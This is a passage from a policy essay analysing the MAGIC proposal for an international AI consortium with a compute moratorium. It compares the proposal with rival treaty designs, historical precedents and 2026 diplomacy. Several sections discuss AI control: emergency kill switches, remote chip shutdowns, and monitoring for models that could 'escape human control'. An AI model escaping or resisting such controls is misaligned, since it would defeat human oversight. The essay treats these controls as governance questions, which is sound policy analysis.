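Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific results, such as extensions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. These might lead to cancer treatments and longer lives. MAGIC would check each result for safety before releasing it, and could then share it with every member, since copying a discovery costs almost nothing.

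Starting with narrow scientific systems doesn't quite match the research sequence, which begins with general models of GPT-4's class. It is also a weak reason to join, because in its early years MAGIC would mostly offer members things that outsiders could also make. DeepMind built AlphaFold without a monopoly, and the moratorium would let others keep working on narrow systems as long as their training stayed under the compute limit.

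General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough, and could automate a large share of paid work. The gains would then be money, which is harder to share than knowledge. The paper calls for "equitable economic distribution" without defining it. If 190 states joined and had $100 billion to divide, equal shares would give each about $530 million, while shares by population would give India about $18 billion and Singapore about $75 million. Members would presumably keep arguing over how to divide the money.

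The paper cites TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent and credits it with giving developing countries access to medicines. TRIPS is an odd choice because it required members to grant patents on medicines. Poorer countries had to campaign for a clear right to override those patents, and a declaration at Doha affirmed that right in 2001.

Wide membership would make the moratorium more effective, but every additional government with access to the research would make secrecy harder. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many states join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. They would choose scientists for their expertise, screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and seek broad national representation where possible. They think states excluded from the research would still join for the economic benefits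 and added safety. They also promise these states meaningful influence over the direction of AI, but a government that can't see the research would struggle to influence it or to check that MAGIC was following its own rules.

### Who could order a shutdown?

*Taking control* gives MAGIC a job that the MAGIC paper does not mention: maintaining an emergency "kill switch" that world leaders could use to halt AI development or withdraw a model from use. Officials would watch for signs of danger, such as a model that could design biological weapons or escape human control. If the risk passed an agreed level, they would raise an alarm and tell the developer or its cloud provider to stop the training run or cut off access. Regular drills would measure how long this took.

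The procedure could work for a model that runs on a company's own servers, but it would do little about one that people had already downloaded, because nobody could find and delete every copy.

It is also unclear how the system would apply to MAGIC itself. The examples in *Taking control* are about companies, but under a moratorium the most dangerous training runs would be MAGIC's own. Its managers would then maintain the switch that could stop their own work. It would be better to give the switch to people who do not work for MAGIC and could cut the power without its consent.

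### Rules the papers leave out

Neither paper gives MAGIC a voting rule. Unanimity would let one government block a decision indefinitely, while a simple majority could impose a risk of extinction on members that had voted against it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by contrast, proposes votes weighted by investment, larger majorities for deployment, and kill switches for every founding government.

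The papers also don't settle who would judge whether a system is safe. *Taking control* mentions "MAGIC researchers and world leaders", but the researchers would be assessing their own work, and most leaders couldn't follow the mathematics. Because the work would be split into compartments, few scientists would know enough about a whole system to judge it. Outside reviewers could help if they had full access, though that would reduce secrecy. Even a flawless proof would show only that the system met its specification. Ammann points out that specifications involve choices about acceptable risk, and wants the people affected to have a say in those choices.

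The MAGIC paper describes member states deploying general-purpose systems but does not specify who would give permission. If each state ran a system on its own computers, dozens of governments would hold copies of a highly sensitive technology. If MAGIC ran the systems centrally, it could cut off a member whose economy depended on them.

Under *Taking control*, MAGIC would set and revise the moratorium threshold, and so help define the limits of its own monopoly. It would also certify the regulators who supervise companies below that threshold. Signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss possible changes, but the paper gives them no stated power to overrule MAGIC.

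The papers don't describe a procedure for dissolving the consortium. A state that lost confidence in MAGIC could leave the treaty, but would then face the export controls on non-members. If MAGIC closed altogether, somebody would have to decide what happened to its models and who would enforce the ban.

### Concentration of power

By law, MAGIC would have no competitors. If its systems could do most of the world's paid work, whoever controlled them could gain enormous economic and military power. Forethought lists "concentration and abuse of power" as a disadvantage of an international project compared with regulated private companies, but lists a lower risk of dictatorship as an advantage over a project run by the United States alone. The concern about concentrated power is therefore stronger if the realistic alternative is several competing companies than if it is a single government.

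Supporters can reply that many states would share control of MAGIC. Forethought argues that each government would fear losing power to the others and so would insist on checks before it signed, which is a good reason to expect some restraint. But Forethought is mainly arguing for a coalition of democracies, partly because few democratic leaders want to become dictators. MAGIC would be open to every state and might have China as a founder, so its supporters can't rely on that reason. *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight", yet some of the overseers would be unelected governments. Governments that restrained one another could still agree to use the technology against their own citizens.

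Shared control also has to extend to the building, because votes in a council would mean little if the host state's police or a group of senior staff could seize the only facility. Singapore would be less able than a great power to exploit such a seizure, but also less able to prevent one. A network of laboratories in several countries would be safer because no government could capture the whole consortium by taking one site, though it would still get whatever models were there. The network would be worse at keeping secrets, but its laboratories could check one another's safety proofs.

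## Whether states would agree, and the rival designs

The MAGIC paper does not discuss whether states would accept the plan. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside in both the abstract and the conclusion, though they sketch a route in two sentences of the conclusion. The United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, would each impose a domestic moratorium. Those moratoriums would become the foundation for a treaty creating MAGIC.

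### The twelve-month schedule

*Taking control* turned this into a schedule that began with the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023. One major country, such as the United States or Britain, would cap training compute and set up a system for shutting down dangerous AI. It would then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit six months after the first. Most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months.

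Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty, but no major power adopted it. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the treaty set a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the MAGIC limit, and its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

Governments did not adopt the national caps either. President Biden signed an executive order two days before the summit, but it only required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MAGIC limit. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At the summit, the United States and China both signed a declaration that warned of possible "catastrophic" harm but set no limits. *Taking control* had graded the possible outcomes in advance, and the summit fell short of "adequate", which required it to acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in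 principle to limit the growth of AI systems.

The second summit met on time, in Seoul in May 2024, and produced voluntary commitments from companies, an approach *Taking control* had already rejected as too weak. Governments also created AI safety institutes to test models. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but doesn't limit compute.

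*Taking control* cites opinion polls as evidence of public support. In an American poll, 82% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, while 78% of British respondents wanted a "global watchdog". Campaigning organisations ran or commissioned both polls, and respondents didn't have to weigh a ban against jobs or prices. The results suggest that a politician could propose a moratorium without outraging voters, but they don't show that voters are demanding one.

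The country that went first would also take a large risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The American lead may have been longer in 2023, but if it was also about six months then, the United States would have lost it by the second summit, half a year before any other country was due to sign.

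### Objections from two of the authors

Hausenloy and Dennis published several objections to this kind of plan a month before the MAGIC paper. Their paper for the United Nations University compared four institutions as possible models for governing AI. One was CERN, the European physics laboratory, and in discussing it they considered an exclusive facility almost identical to MAGIC.

Hausenloy and Dennis pointed out that CERN is not a governance body. Its founders built it because none of them could pursue advanced nuclear physics alone, and it never stopped anyone else from building an accelerator. Frontier AI companies can already do the work alone and want to profit from it separately. Hausenloy and Dennis thought this was closer to an arms race than to a shared scientific project.

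This objection would defeat a proposal for a voluntary laboratory, but it is weaker against MAGIC, because companies would not need a reason to merge their work if the law forbade them to continue alone. Governments would have to pass that law, however, and Hausenloy and Dennis recognised that success depended mainly on the United States, which hosted most of the leading developers. They expected the US government to prefer its own regulators to international ones.

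They also feared that by the time states had set up an exclusive laboratory, frontier AI might run on consumer hardware. So far this has not happened with the most capable models, which developers still train in large data centres, although matching the capabilities of older models has become much cheaper. Their objection applied to a laboratory without other controls, and the MAGIC paper adds a compute limit and restrictions on chips.

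Speed was another concern, and the MAGIC paper offers no solution to it. The International Civil Aviation Organization takes an average of two years to adopt a new air travel standard, and Hausenloy and Dennis thought a global AI treaty would be "extraordinarily difficult" in the existing geopolitical climate.

### Norms first or a ban first?

Hausenloy and Dennis advised the UN to build norms and consensus before attempting technical regulation. They thought the most promising first step was a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence but cannot enforce anything. They also wanted the UN to hold regional consultations on acceptable risk, leading to a Universal Declaration on AI in 2024. Binding agreements would include only practices that had already worked in several countries.

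That advice can fit with MAGIC as the early part of a longer process. Hausenloy and Dennis thought that all 193 UN members might eventually sign a binding framework with strict safety requirements. The MAGIC paper welcomes a scientific observatory or an auditing body as a complement to the consortium. Both papers propose starting with the United States and China, and the UN paper concedes that a deal among a few countries could cover the vast majority of advanced development. The UN paper also proposes something close to a moratorium, arguing that private developers should not continue unrestricted frontier work until governments can evaluate their models.

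The two papers conflict over timing. The MAGIC paper calls for an immediate restriction on everyone outside the consortium, whereas Hausenloy and Dennis expected binding governance to take years of building trust and expertise. They warned that if the UN overreached too early, the countries and companies that mattered most might dismiss it. A treaty body that banned frontier training before its members agreed on the danger would run the same risk.

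Waiting has drawbacks too, because developers keep training larger models while diplomats negotiate. The gradual approach has at least produced institutions, such as the independent scientific panel on AI that UN members committed to in 2024, which now exists.

### Ozone, petrol and the atomic bomb

The MAGIC paper's main evidence that states can reach such an agreement is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which they phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually ratified it. Its incentives resembled MAGIC's. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and richer countries later paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch.

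However, the chemical industry could make substitutes for CFCs, so DuPont, the largest producer, could switch from one refrigerant to another. Hausenloy and Dennis note that chemical companies advised the negotiators on the cost of switching while lobbying for more time, and that a complete phase-out still took over a decade. An AI company under the moratorium would have no comparable substitute to sell, because nobody has yet built the safer general-purpose systems that MAGIC is supposed to develop, and MAGIC would own them if it succeeded.

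The switch from leaded to unleaded petrol, another of the paper's examples, has the same weakness as a precedent. Refiners knew how to make unleaded fuel. Countries also acted one by one, over about half a century, and a country that banned lead early gained cleaner air whatever its neighbours did. Stopping the training of frontier models at home, however, does little to protect a country from a system built elsewhere.

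A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments, and the plan failed. States later accepted a weaker system in which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own them.

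MAGIC would raise the same question of who gives up what, and when, because the leading state would have to halt its companies before it could be sure its rivals had halted theirs. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, thinks a better negotiating process could succeed where the original failed. The coalition is trying to persuade Trump to pursue a treaty with China, and describes the opportunity as "narrow but real".

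### What would a state gain by joining?

When Miotti presented MAGIC in *Time*, the researcher David Manheim wrote on an online forum that the missing component was "getting buy-in from the major actors - countries and companies". Manheim thought this mattered more than which solution anyone proposed.

The two MAGIC papers offer states a share of the benefits, access to expertise, some influence over AI and a safer world. States that refused would face export controls and perhaps sanctions. These incentives work best on countries that have little chance of building advanced AI themselves, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a state has a probability *p* of winning the race to advanced AI, and the race has a probability *r* of ending in catastrophe. Under the treaty, the state would receive a share *s* of the gains, with a smaller probability *q* of catastrophe. If it cares only about its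 expected share of the gains, it should join when:

*s*(1 − *q*) > *p*(1 − *r*)

Suppose a leading state has a 70% chance of winning the race, and a treaty offers it a tenth of the gains with a 2% risk of catastrophe. The state should join only if it thinks the race has more than an 86% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the treaty offered it 52% of the gains, that threshold would fall to 27%. A state with no chance of winning should join whatever the race's risk of catastrophe.

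The figures are invented, and the formula treats losing the race as no better than extinction. Most governments would disagree, so a lower risk of extinction than the formula requires might persuade them to join. But the formula shows why equal sharing, which makes MAGIC attractive to most of the world, makes it a poor deal for the one or two states it needs most. Those states would join only if the treaty gave them more than an equal share or their leaders were very frightened of AI.

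### Designs that followed

Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", gives the leader more. It is named after the international satellite organisation and would begin with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the equity, so it could decide routine matters alone, but major decisions would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

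The other founders could offer the United States money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. This explains American motives much more concretely than the MAGIC papers do. The explanation is less convincing for China, which could join later but would not be a founder. Forethought reserves 10% of the equity for countries that stop training frontier models, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9% of all equity. China could buy more, but would still be joining a project with an American majority.

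Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose an agreement led jointly by the United States and China. It would set the same 10^24 FLOP limit as MAGIC and monitor training above 10^22 FLOP. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would close one of MAGIC's largest gaps but require inspectors to interview researchers and monitor their work.

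The agreement would not create an exclusive laboratory. A jointly monitored development project appears only among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, perhaps decades later. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist and suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

Miotti moved in a similar direction. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and three co-authors published through ControlAI in 2024, begins with a ban of about 20 years on superintelligence. It would also prohibit AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems or can escape human control. International oversight and safety research come in later phases. The plan revises MAGIC by putting the ban first and no longer basing it on compute alone.

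Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let companies keep developing frontier models. National AI safety institutes would audit any model above a compute threshold, including during training, and governments would have to pause its development if an institute found the risk unacceptable. The treaty would cover both civilian and military models, and would need both the United States and China to take part. Scholefield and colleagues explicitly reject an exemption for an international laboratory like MAGIC.

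A government could accept this more easily, since its companies would stop only if they failed an audit. But an institute might have full access only to models from its own country. China and the United States would then each have to trust the other's auditors to halt the other's companies. Britain's institute has also acknowledged that current tests cannot certify a model as safe, so an audit could easily miss the danger that should trigger a pause.

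In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), hosted by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies pool their computers, researchers and data to build frontier models without the United States or China. Their plan includes no ban. By their count, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. They hope to make up the difference by improving methods and attracting researchers home. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who have already moved to America.

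This project would give its members more independence and something to bargain with in later negotiations. It would also add another competitor to the race that MAGIC was supposed to end.

| Design | Members | Ban on others | Enforcement | What members build together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states | Above 10^24 FLOP | Cloud providers, mutual verification, export controls | Safer advanced AI |
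| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies, then others | Frontier training in member states | Exclusion from AI trade | AGI, then superintelligence |
| Halt on superintelligence | The US and China, then others | Above 10^24 FLOP, plus some research | Chip monitoring, inspections, sanctions | Nothing at the frontier |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The US, China and others | Only after a failed audit | Safety institutes and national governments | Nothing |
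| Mid-sized powers' project | Mid-sized economies | None | None needed | Frontier models |

States could also enforce a monopoly by threatening to disable any project that broke the rules. In one version, an international body would hold most of the world's advanced chips, and a large minority of its members could switch them off remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack a data centre. These powers would make it harder for any government to take control of the shared project. But a bloc of states could shut it down for political reasons, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war.

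### Diplomacy in late 2026

International diplomacy is still much closer to the UN paper's advice than to MAGIC. On 23 November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The deadline is as short as the one in *Taking control*, but he is asking for far less. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

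Guterres was speaking at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. The country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. They also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. MAGIC could allow small national projects below its limit, but Mottley's principle is hard to reconcile with a monopoly at the frontier.

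The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, as Xinhua reported. Guterres also asked for greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, but neither request would restrict anyone's training runs.

In Washington, Trump and a group of technology executives reached an agreement in September that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue without one. Restraint now has more corporate support than Hausenloy and Dennis could count on in 2023, but a company that wants everyone to slow down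 may still refuse to hand its work to an international body.

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should use the new scientific panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. The Dialogue's second session is due in May 2027, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). That would leave about six months before Guterres's deadline.
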